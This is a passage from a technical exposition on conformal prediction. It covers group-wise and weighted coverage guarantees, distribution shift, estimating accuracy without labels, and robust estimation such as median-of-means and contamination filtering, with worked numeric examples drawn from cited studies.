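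For 95% confidence that the group's coverage is at least 90%, the engineer needs 29 of these patients, as in the general case. A random sample must contain about 3,800 patients to have a 95% chance of including that many. Lowering α to 1% raises the bare minimum to 99 patients with the disorder, or about 9,900 patients in all. Since each group's guarantee does not depend on its share of the calibration set, it is cheaper to recruit patients with the disorder directly, provided they are a random sample of the patients with the disorder that the system will be used on.

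If a group has too few calibration cases, the correct threshold is infinite, but a program may use the largest available score instead, which hides the shortage. Average coverage is then only about n/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases in the group, or 83% for five cases. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, found this pattern, with coverage of about 60% in groups with a single calibration case. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) left group-wise methods out of its main results because their coverage varied so much in small subgroups.

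Calibrating separately for each group works well with enough data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared coverage in twelve groups defined by race and education. With a single threshold, coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3%. Separate calibration raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5%, and the lowest coverage for any group was 89.7%.

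An engineer can also define groups by their true label, so that, for example, 90% of patients who have a stroke get a set that includes "stroke". The true label is unknown at prediction time, so the method compares each candidate label's score with the scores of calibration cases that have that label. A label with too few calibration cases goes into every set. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) tests this method on photographs of 330 plant species, the most common of which had a hundred times as many pictures as the rarest. At a target of 95%, the average set contained 263 species. Standard calibration gave sets of about six species but covered rare species poorly. At a target of 90%, its average coverage across species was only 65.6% when each of the 33 rarest counted ten times as much as each of the others.

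### Overlapping groups and reweighted populations

A patient can be over 80, diabetic and female at once. Calibrating separately for every combination of groups would soon leave very few calibration examples in each. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by letting the threshold vary with the input. Each group gets a number, and a patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for the patient's groups.

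The numbers come from quantile regression, which uses an asymmetric loss like the one in conformalized quantile regression. At α = 10%, each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit by which a score falls short. At the best fit, a slight change in one group's number cannot reduce the total loss. Ignoring cases that lie exactly on their threshold, this means that nine times as many group members are below their thresholds as above, so exactly 10% of the group is above. This holds for every group at once.

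As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new case, with the score that a candidate answer would give it. The candidate stays in the set if its score is at most the fitted threshold. Because the fit treats the new case like the others, exchangeability gives it the same chance of a miss as the rest of its group. For i.i.d. data, *m* groups and scores with a continuous distribution,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1)·P(X ∈ G)).

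The lower limit is the guarantee, and the upper limit shows how much data is needed to keep coverage close to it. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, a group with 10% of the population has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group with 1% of the population, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula does not rule out needlessly large sets. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

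The same method works when a function f(x) gives some inputs more weight than others, rather than marking who belongs to a group. The weight could, for example, be proportional to the share of older people in a town. The guarantee then holds for the population reweighted in this way, provided that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. It covers every nonnegative weighting that the engineer can form by adding multiples of the chosen functions.

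Gibbs and colleagues tested this on data about violent crime in American communities, with 650 communities for calibration and a coverage target of 90%. They weighted the communities equally and then by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. Standard calibration met the target only with equal weights, while their method met it with all five weightings. Their method also improved coverage in the communities with the highest shares of each group, although its guarantee did not apply to those communities. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups defined by inputs and answers together.

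### Averages over groups

If many groups are too small for their own guarantees, the engineer can guarantee only the average over groups, weighted equally or by chosen weights. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do this for groups of labels. Each calibration case in a group with weight *w* and N cases gets the weight w/N, and the threshold is a weighted quantile of all the scores. To guarantee the average, the method lowers α by the largest value of w/N. With 330 equally weighted species, this lowers α by only 0.3 percentage points even if one species has a single calibration picture. A species with no picture counts as having an infinite score, so the sets become useless only if such species hold too much of the total weight.

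On the plant photographs, the method reached 95% coverage, averaged over species, with 9.2 labels per set, compared with 263 for separate calibration. Adjusting the score for how common each species is reduced the method's set size to 4.4 labels.

Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, apply the idea to other losses. They multiply each calibration loss by its group's weight divided by the group's share of the population, and then use ordinary conformal risk control. In their polyp experiment, the largest 5% of polyps had a weight of 0.65, so each of their losses was multiplied by 13. This raises the largest possible loss, B, from 1 to about 13. With 400 calibration images, the correction B/(n + 1) uses up 3.2 of the 10 percentage points that α allows, and with fewer than 129 images the method could not work. The group shares, which Combes and colleagues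 estimate from the training data, also have to be accurate. If the largest polyps actually made up 4% of cases, their effective weight would be 0.52 instead of 0.65.

With standard risk control, the weighted average share of polyp pixels missed was 19.7%, about twice the 10% limit. The new method reduced it to 8.9%, but the worst group still averaged 11.7%, because a good result in one group can offset a bad one in another in the weighted average. Calibrating each group separately kept every group below 10% on average and would have been the better choice here. On street scenes grouped by how much road they showed, however, some groups were too small for separate calibration, and the areas it marked were on average 51 times as large as the true ones, compared with seven times for the new method.

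### Groups that nobody named

All these methods leave the choice of groups to the user. Gibbs and colleagues recommend basing it on knowledge of the subject and accept that others may disagree with the choices in their examples. Combes and colleagues want experts to design the groups and to give more weight to rare defects with severe consequences. Giving 65% of the weight to 5% of the polyps is a judgement about harm, which can't be determined from calibration data. Gibbs and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant variables makes the sets larger, so including every possible group isn't a solution.

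Coverage can remain as poor as before for groups that are not calibrated separately. If the hospital calibrates separately for men and women, and the kidney condition is equally common in both, each sex has 90% coverage but the kidney patients still have almost none, which the results by sex do not reveal.

One response is to search for cases where the model is unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model to estimate where the first is reliable, then defines overlapping groups by applying cut-offs such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to that estimate. Gibbs and colleagues did something similar with microscope images of cells from 14 experiments. Because the experiment behind a new image would be unknown, they trained a model to recognise it and calibrated on that model's outputs, which made coverage much more even across experiments.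 Such methods help only if the second model can recognise the group for which the first performs poorly.

Another response is to calibrate on the cases most similar to the new one. In the tests of *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), this sometimes improved coverage in subgroups, but it often made the prediction sets much larger and the results unstable across random splits. In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) instead limit how unevenly misses are distributed across inputs. They average the miss rate over a neighbourhood of each input and bound the root mean square of these local rates, which penalises large values more than an ordinary average. If the root mean square is at most 10%, no more than 1% of inputs can have a local miss rate of 100%, compared with 10% of inputs under a marginal guarantee.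 A group scattered thinly among other patients can still have a high miss rate, because the local averages mostly reflect the other patients.

Lowering the overall error rate is the only protection that needs no search and no notion of similarity. If the sets are wrong for 1% of all patients, they can be wrong for at most 10% of any group that makes up a tenth of the patients, even if the records do not show who belongs to it. To keep the error rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, the sets must be calibrated at αδ instead of α. For α = 10% and groups as small as 1%, the overall error rate must be 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration cases and usually gives much wider intervals.

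Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better for all groups of that size. Roughly speaking, the data cannot rule out that the missed cases form a group of their own. They suggest protecting only groups of similar patients, such as everyone within a certain distance of a given patient on a chosen measure. That can allow narrower intervals, but it protects the kidney patients as a group only if the measure depends on kidney function.

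## When new data differ from the calibration data

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The threshold stays fixed after calibration, and coverage in use is the share of new scores at or below it. If the new scores tend to be larger than the calibration scores, coverage falls. The system's output may not reveal this, because the sets can look the same as before.

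A distribution shift harms coverage only if it changes the scores. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving. A simple model predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds by assuming that it keeps its speed and heading. Calibrating at 90% on vehicles that drove straight gave a circle with a radius of about 20 metres around the predicted position. For turning vehicles, the circle contained the true position only 67% of the time. Moving from Boston to Singapore, however, made almost no difference to coverage, because the model's errors were about as large in both cities.

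### Eight predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight models that each predict one field of a sales order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained the models on orders placed before February 2020. Lee then used half of the orders from February to July 2020 to calibrate for 90% coverage, and the other half for a first check of that coverage. The main test used orders placed after July 2020. Lee trained 50 versions of each model and averaged the results.

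| Predicted field | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Reliance on the most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
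| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |

Every calibration set had more than 35,000 cases, so chance variation in calibration cannot explain the drops. Lee attributes the worst results to models that relied heavily on a single input whose values had changed. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied on the order's document number, and only 2% of the document numbers in the training and test data occurred in both. The sales-office model also relied heavily on one input, but it could use the sales organisation instead, whose values had changed much less.

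Document numbers also change in normal times, but the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the test on data from only 2018 and 2019.

Three standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. Reliance on one input predicted the loss much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This evidence is exploratory because there were only eight tasks and the number of possible answers also correlated with the loss. The link with reliance held when Lee added eight datasets from other fields and adjusted for the number of answers. It was much weaker for neural networks and random forests than for the boosted decision trees in the main study.

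The worst models also became more confident as they became less accurate, so their prediction sets shrank. A user who took small sets as a sign of reliability would have trusted these models more than before.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Suppose a hospital calibrates a system on patients, 20% of whom are over 70. The threshold covers 95% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones, or 90% overall. In a town where half the patients are over 70, the same threshold covers only 82.5%. If age is the only difference, the engineer can correct this without new labels by counting each older calibration patient 2.5 times (50/20) and each younger one 0.625 times (50/80).

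Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended this idea to arbitrary inputs. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of answers for any given input stays the same. The weight of a case is the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the probability densities of the input in the old and new populations. For a new input *x*, the threshold is the smallest calibration score such that the cases with that score or a lower one have a combined weight of at least

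(1 − α)·(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

If the calibration cases' weights add up to less than this, the threshold is infinite. When all weights are equal, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction.

The proof adapts the ranking argument. Among *n* + 1 exchangeable cases, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, case *i* is the new one with probability proportional to w(Xᵢ), so the proof replaces ordinary ranks with weighted ranks, and the coverage is again at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same strategy for label shift, where the mix of answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer do not, as when a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.

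Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with known weights. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases at a target of 90%, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Its coverage varied more from one random split to the next, because uneven weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

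(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

For 1,000 calibration patients in the hospital example, this gives 640.

When a few cases have large weights, more calibration data are needed for the same guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one. Its members have a weight of about 21. Earlier bounds on the coverage of one particular calibration set depended on the largest weight, as if the set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves a bound that depends mainly on the average weight among the share α of the new population with the largest weights. For α = 5% that average is 5.2, so 10,000 calibration cases count as about 1,900 in the new bound, compared with 480 in the earlier ones.

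In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Pournaderi cites a result of Lei and Candès that errors in the weights reduce average coverage by at most half their mean absolute size. If the engineer believes that 40% of the town's patients are over 70 when the true figure is 50%, coverage can be up to ten percentage points too low. The share of patients over 70 is easy to estimate, but a likelihood ratio for images or long medical records is not. If some kind of new input never occurs in the calibration population, no finite weight can make up for its absence.

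The assumption that only the inputs changed is even harder to defend, because unlabelled data cannot confirm it. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that language models' coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the context included other models' unanimous wrong answers, although the question was unchanged.

### Giving old data less weight

An engineer who cannot say how the data have changed may still believe that recent cases resemble the next one more than old cases do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* analyses weights between zero and one that the engineer fixes without looking at the data. A case that is *k* steps old might get the weight 0.99ᵏ, for instance. The new case has a weight of one. The coverage is then at least 1 − α minus

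Σ wᵢ·d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where Z is the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, Zⁱ is the same sequence with case *i* and the new case swapped, and d is the total variation distance. If swapping the two cases makes no detectable difference, case *i* costs nothing. For independent data, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

Suppose the data are independent and their distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step. A case *k* steps old then contributes a distance of at most 0.0002*k*. With 1,000 cases, the bound on the loss of coverage is ten percentage points if the cases are weighted equally and two points if they have weights of 0.99ᵏ.

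The weighted threshold is less stable because it effectively depends on fewer cases, about 200. Reducing the weights of older cases faster makes it even less stable. With weights of 0.8ᵏ, the calibration cases have a combined weight of four and the new case has a weight of one, or one-fifth of the total. Because that share exceeds α = 10%, the threshold is always infinite.

If the data are exchangeable, the fixed weights preserve the guarantee, but weights based on an estimated likelihood ratio may not. The bound also holds when distances between the full data are replaced with distances between the scores, which can be much smaller. For example, if a new camera slightly changes every pixel of an image but the model's errors stay the same, coverage does not change.

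On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted method stayed close to it. But a figure like two percentage points is only as reliable as the assumed rate of drift, and after a sudden change even the most recent calibration cases are out of date.

### Allowing for every shift up to a given size

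A more cautious approach is to define an ambiguity set, the set of distributions under which the method must remain valid, and choose the threshold for the worst distribution in it. Engineers can also train a model against such a set, but here the model stays fixed.

Suppose the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data is at most 0.05. The chance that a score exceeds the threshold is then at most five percentage points higher on the new data, so an engineer who wants 90% coverage can calibrate at 95%. With 999 calibration cases, the threshold is the 950th smallest score instead of the 900th. To be 95% confident that the particular threshold chosen gives 90% coverage on the new data, the engineer would use about the 961st.

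How much an interval widens at a higher coverage level depends on the tail of the errors. Moving from 90% to 95% coverage widens it by 19% if the errors are Gaussian and by 30% if they follow a Laplace distribution. The same reasoning applies to risk control, because the expected value of a loss between zero and B can rise by at most B times the distance between the calibration and new distributions.

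The method stops being useful when the budget for the shift reaches α. If both are 10%, the engineer would have to calibrate at 100%, and every set would contain every possible answer. For a tolerance of one in a million, the two distributions would have to agree to within one in a million on every event, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

A second kind of budget limits how far the scores can move. If a worn sensor adds at most half a metre to any error, adding half a metre to the threshold is enough to compensate. Long and colleagues combine both kinds, allowing a share ρ of the cases to change arbitrarily and the scores of the rest to rise by at most η. The engineer calibrates at 1 − α + ρ, with a margin for the size of the calibration set, and then adds η to the threshold.

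An experiment on ImageNet calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clean pictures and tested it on 49,000 others with added noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. The target was 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets. Without correction, coverage under noise fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The corrected method used ρ = 2% and η = 0.002, with scores ranging from zero to one. With the mildest motion blur, its coverage was 96%, and it reached 90% in all 200 trials. Its prediction sets typically contained about seven of the 1,000 labels, compared with two for the uncorrected method.

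The guarantee held at the two lowest severities for all three kinds of damage. Above those, the fixed budget was too small. Another version of the method kept its coverage up at higher severities, but partly by returning all 1,000 labels, which it did in a third of trials even at the mildest blur.

A larger budget would not have restored coverage under the strongest noise. Coverage fell from about 90% to 50%, so the score distributions differ by about 0.4 in total variation, four times what α = 10% can accommodate. Allowing for a rise in the scores instead would soon make the prediction sets include every label, because these scores cannot exceed one.

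Distances in metres have no such upper limit. For the turning vehicles, a budget of 5% and five metres raised coverage from 67% to 97% and the radius of the circle from 20 to 37 metres. Coverage doesn't measure whether a car can still plan a route around circles of that size.

### Where the budget could come from

In the ImageNet test, Long and colleagues used labels for the damaged images to choose the budget so that a simpler version of their method reached 90% coverage at the lowest severity. An engineer preparing for an unknown shift has no such labels. Long and colleagues list estimating the budget from data, with a guarantee that accounts for the estimation error, as an open problem.

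Engineers can sometimes use physical knowledge to set a budget for how much new data may differ from the calibration data. For example, a manufacturer may specify how much a sensor's noise grows with temperature, and a test can measure how much this changes the model's scores. The resulting budget covers only noise from temperature changes.

Past shifts are another source of evidence about how far new data may differ from the calibration data. Suppose a company has installed a system in 19 hospitals and measured in each how far the scores differed from the calibration data. If the next hospital is exchangeable with these, the chance that its shift is larger than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. This figure depends on the number of hospitals, so more patient records from the same 19 would not improve it. Measurement error in each hospital adds to the chance. If the company started with the hospitals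 most like its own, it would have a poor case for assuming that the next one is exchangeable with them.

Engineers may also be able to tie the shift to something observable. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the behaviour of other road users depends on a measurable quantity such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce trajectories for any given density. In use, the car measures the density, generates matching trajectories and calibrates its prediction regions on them. An ambiguity set covers the remaining mismatch between the generated and the real trajectories. This set can need a much smaller budget than one that covers a shift between light and heavy traffic. But the engineer still has to justify the budget, and the measured quantity has to capture whatever affects behaviour, which traffic density alone does not do if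 drivers behave differently in the rain.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In general, a model's accuracy on new data cannot be estimated from the inputs alone. Such an estimate would be useful because new inputs are often plentiful long before anyone knows the right answers. But suppose the patients in two towns have identical X-rays, and a certain faint shadow means a tumour in one town and a harmless scar from a local infection in the other. A model that reports a tumour whenever the shadow appears is right in the first town and wrong in the second. Any method that uses only the model and the unlabelled images must still give the same estimate for both towns.

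The covariate shift assumption rules out this example but does not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, for learners with labelled data from an old population and unlabelled data from a new one, covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning, even when combined with either similar input distributions or the existence of one classifier that is accurate on both populations. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a model's accuracy on the new population is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor for it. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on a stated or unstated assumption about the shift.

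One such assumption is conditional independence, which Steinhardt and Liang used in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016). Suppose a car has separate pedestrian detectors for its camera, radar and lidar. Given whether a pedestrian is there, the three detectors make their mistakes independently. In the simplest case, each detector is equally accurate whether or not a pedestrian is present. Let aᵢ be twice the accuracy of detector *i* minus one, so that guessing gives zero and perfection gives one. For any two detectors, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is then aᵢaⱼ. The engineer can measure this without labels and solve for each detector:

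a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃).

If camera and radar agree 74% of the time, camera and lidar 66%, and radar and lidar 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁ = 0.8, so the camera's detector is 90% accurate, the radar's 80% and the lidar's 70%. The agreement rates would be the same if all three detectors were wrong as often as they seem to be right, so the engineer also has to assume that they are better than chance.

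Steinhardt and Liang's general method allows more than two possible answers, different error rates for different answers, and losses, such as the log loss, that split into one part for each source of information. It makes one structural assumption and needs no new labels. The relation between inputs and answers can change, and the method does not require a formula for the distribution.

The assumption fails when one cause affects all the detectors. Suppose three detectors are each 90% accurate and independent in clear conditions, but 10% of cases are in heavy spray, where all three give the same wrong answer. Each detector's true accuracy is then 81%, but the formula gives 91% because the detectors agree so often. This failure is hard to detect from the data. If a detector's error rate can depend on whether a pedestrian is present, there are seven unknowns (two error rates for each detector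 and the share of cases with a pedestrian). The detectors' joint answers supply only seven independent frequencies, which leaves none to test the assumption.

Later methods have mostly relied on the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a cut-off so that the share of old cases below it equals the known error rate on old cases. The share of new cases below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate. For example, if a model errs on 8% of old cases and 8% of old cases have a confidence below 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If 15% of new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 15%. This method worked better than earlier ones on various image collections. It depends on confidence falling as errors rise, but in Lee's worst cases confidence rose with errors.

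Another approach calibrates on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, show why this is risky. The model's top-ranked label always has the lowest score, so the threshold is too low. The sets then contain at most one label, barring ties, and their coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy. On noisy images from a 100-class dataset, coverage was 26% at a target of 80%. Keeping the old threshold would have given 56%.

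Siahkali and colleagues replace the pseudo-label with a random one wherever the model is uncertain, which raises the threshold. On the same images, coverage rose to 86%, with 25 labels per set on average, compared with 17 for calibration on true labels. On very noisy handwritten digits, coverage reached only 53%. They also prove a lower limit on coverage, but calculating it requires the model's loss on the old data, its sensitivity to changes in the input and an assumed size for the shift, which is another form of budget.

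### A small labelled sample from the new population

A few labels from the new data can reveal a large drop in coverage, which no amount of unlabelled data can establish. In Lee's study, the payment-terms model's coverage fell to 13.7%. Checking ten randomly chosen new orders would almost certainly have revealed five or more misses. If coverage had still been 90%, the chance of that many misses would have been only 0.2%. Smaller drops take more labels to detect, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the range of miss rates consistent with a given sample.

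The labelled sample can also replace the old calibration set. If it is a random sample of the new population, split conformal prediction gives its usual average coverage guarantee for that population, whatever the shift was. With 200 new labels and α = 10%, the threshold's coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points.

Recalibration does not make an outdated model any better at recognising hard cases, so coverage may be high for familiar inputs and low for new ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* addresses this with the second model described earlier, which predicts whether the old one is right. Part of the new sample trains this audit model, whose task is easier than learning the original one afresh. When there are two possible answers, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence.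 If the old model diagnoses a tumour and the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this is right, the new probabilities are 60% for a tumour and 40% for none. The rest of the new sample then calibrates the prediction sets, so the average guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor.

The paper tests this on microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour. The old model came from one hospital, and a tenth of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary recalibration fell well below 90% on images where the old model was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage on those images while keeping the sets about as small. Retraining the whole model produced needlessly large sets.

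With very few labels, the audit model learns little, and splitting the sample between training and calibration leaves even fewer for each. The labels also have to arrive in time. A radiologist can label 200 scans in days, but finding out whether a patient's cancer returns within five years takes five years. By then the population may have changed again, and the guarantee covers only the population the sample came from.

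## Training with uncertain, contaminated or unrepresentative data

Most of the methods so far test a trained model or add prediction sets to it, whereas robust training changes the model itself. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. That average is a poor guide if a few records are extreme or wrong, or if the mix of cases differs from the mix in use.

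### Averages and extreme values

Suppose an engineer measures the delay of a car's brakes 15 times, in milliseconds, and the logger fails once:

12, 9, 15, 10, 14, 9, 11, 13, **900**, 8, 12, 10, 14, 13, 12.

One extreme reading raises the average to 70.8, although all the others lie between 8 and 15. Similarly, one example with an enormous loss can outweigh the rest in a training step, because each step follows an average over many examples.

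Median-of-means limits the influence of any single value.

1. Divide the data into *k* blocks of equal size.
2. Compute the average of each block.
3. Take the median of these averages.

Splitting the readings, in the order above, into five blocks of three gives block averages of 12, 11, 308, 10 and 13. Their median is 12. The faulty reading affects only one block's average, and the median does not depend on how far off that average is.

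Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove a guarantee that assumes only i.i.d. data with a finite variance σ². With *n* readings and about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, the error is at most

σ·√(32 ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts with Chebyshev's inequality. If each block has *m* readings, its average has a standard deviation of σ/√m, so it is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half the blocks are. Since each block has at most a one-in-four chance of this and the blocks are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability to e^(−k/8).

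Finite variance alone guarantees the ordinary average only Chebyshev's margin of σ/√(nδ), which Lugosi and Mendelson note is essentially the best possible for that estimator. Median-of-means has the greatest advantage when the engineer needs high confidence. With 11,100 readings, a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a one-in-a-million allowed chance of a larger error, the margin is 95 centimetres for the ordinary average and 2 centimetres for median-of-means with 111 blocks of 100. If the readings were Gaussian, the ordinary average would have a margin of half a centimetre. At 95% confidence, however, Chebyshev's margin for the ordinary average is less than half as wide as the margin for median-of-means.

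No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For any estimator, there is a distribution with variance σ² for which the error exceeds σ·√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. Minsker (2023), in *Efficient median of means estimator*, credits Lee and Valiant with a 2020 estimator that also needs only finite variance and whose constant approaches √2, a quarter of √32, as the required confidence rises.

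The engineer has to choose the confidence level before computing the estimate, because it determines the number of blocks. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no estimator can achieve this kind of guarantee at all confidence levels at once if the only assumption is that the variance is finite. If the third moment is also finite, which means somewhat lighter tails, one number of blocks works for a wide range of levels. The method also works if the variance is infinite but a slightly lower moment is finite, though the error then shrinks more slowly with more data.

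The blocks matter when the data are skewed, though for the 15 brake readings the overall median is also 12. If 1% of cases have a loss of 100 and the rest have none, the average loss is 1 but the median is zero. A block of 1,000 cases contains about ten of the large losses, so its average is close to 1. A block of ten usually contains none, and median-of-means would then return zero. That error is within the guarantee's margin of 6.3 for blocks of ten, but it would be dangerous in a risk estimate, so the blocks have to be large enough to contain the failures that matter.

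### When a fixed share of the data is wrong

Finite variance allows for rare extreme values, but it still assumes that every record comes from the right distribution. The statistician Peter Huber dropped that assumption in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, the observed data come from the mixture

(1 − ε)·P + ε·N,

where P is the distribution of interest, N can be any distribution at all, and ε is the share of bad data. A stronger version lets an adversary inspect the clean sample and replace up to a fraction ε of it.

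Contamination causes an error that no amount of data can remove. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable if they differ by at most ε in total variation. Suppose a sensor shows an error of zero in 99% of readings and about one metre in the other 1%. If the large readings are genuine, the errors have a mean of one centimetre and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If they come from a faulty logger, the true mean is zero. Both explanations fit Huber's model with ε = 1% and produce identical data, so any estimate of the mean must be wrong by at least half a centimetre under one of them.

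In general, the two means differ by σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), or about σ√ε when ε is small. The unavoidable error is therefore of order σ√ε if the engineer knows only that the variance is bounded. Stronger assumptions about the clean data reduce this error by ruling out some of the explanations.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the unavoidable error | With 1% bad data, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
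| Bounded variance | σ√ε | 0.10σ |
| Bounded fourth moment | σε^(3/4) | 0.03σ |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | σε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.02σ |
| Gaussian | σε | 0.01σ |

For a single quantity, median-of-means comes within a constant factor of the first row. With 1% bad data and blocks of 12 records, the bad records can spoil at most 12% of the blocks. If there are many blocks, most block means will almost certainly be within 2σ/√12, or 0.58σ, of the true mean, and so will their median.

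### Filtering in many dimensions

Training involves averaging long lists of numbers, such as lists with one number for each model parameter. Taking the median of each number separately gives a small error in each, but Diakonikolas and Kane show that for lists of *d* numbers these errors can add up to about ε√d, where ε is the fraction of the data that is contaminated. The Tukey median, a generalisation that considers every direction at once, avoids this, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large *d*.

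Removing points that are far from the others doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of one in each, ordinary Gaussian points are about 100 units from the centre. An adversary can place 1% of the data 100 units from the centre, all in the same direction. These points move the average by one unit, even though their distances from the centre are typical.

Together, however, the bad points inflate the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. This always happens when a small share of points moves the average far. To move it by Δ, a fraction ε of the points must lie about Δ/ε away on average, which adds at least Δ²/ε to the variance. If no direction has an unusually large variance, the bad points can't have moved the average far, and there is no need to find them.

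Filtering algorithms use this fact.

1. Compute the direction in which the data have the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software can find quickly.
2. If that variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly have, return the average of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, give each of the most extreme points in that direction a score equal to its squared distance from the average along it. Remove each of these points with a probability proportional to its score.
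4. Return to step 1.

In the example, the bad points all have the maximum score, so a single round removes them. A subtler adversary would spread them out, and the filter would then also remove some good points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, on average, the filter removes at least as many bad points as good ones. Losing a few good points does little harm if the clean data are "stable", meaning that removing any small share of them barely changes their mean or their variance in any direction. The final error is then of order σ√ε regardless of dimension, which is the best possible order under bounded variance.

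The guarantee requires enough data for the clean points to be stable. Diakonikolas and Kane put this at about d/ε points, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the contaminated fraction. With 10,000 dimensions and 1% contamination, that is about a million points. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on the share of bad data, which the engineer must justify from knowledge of how the data arose.

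The first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension date from 2016. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the amount of data that filtering needs and extended it to distributions with bounded variance. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) studies versions that reduce the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. Each step needs only one top eigenvector, and the error grows with the required confidence as slowly as it does for median-of-means. The paper's error bound also replaces the number of dimensions with the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. The effective rank can be much smaller than the number of dimensions if the data vary mainly in a few directions.

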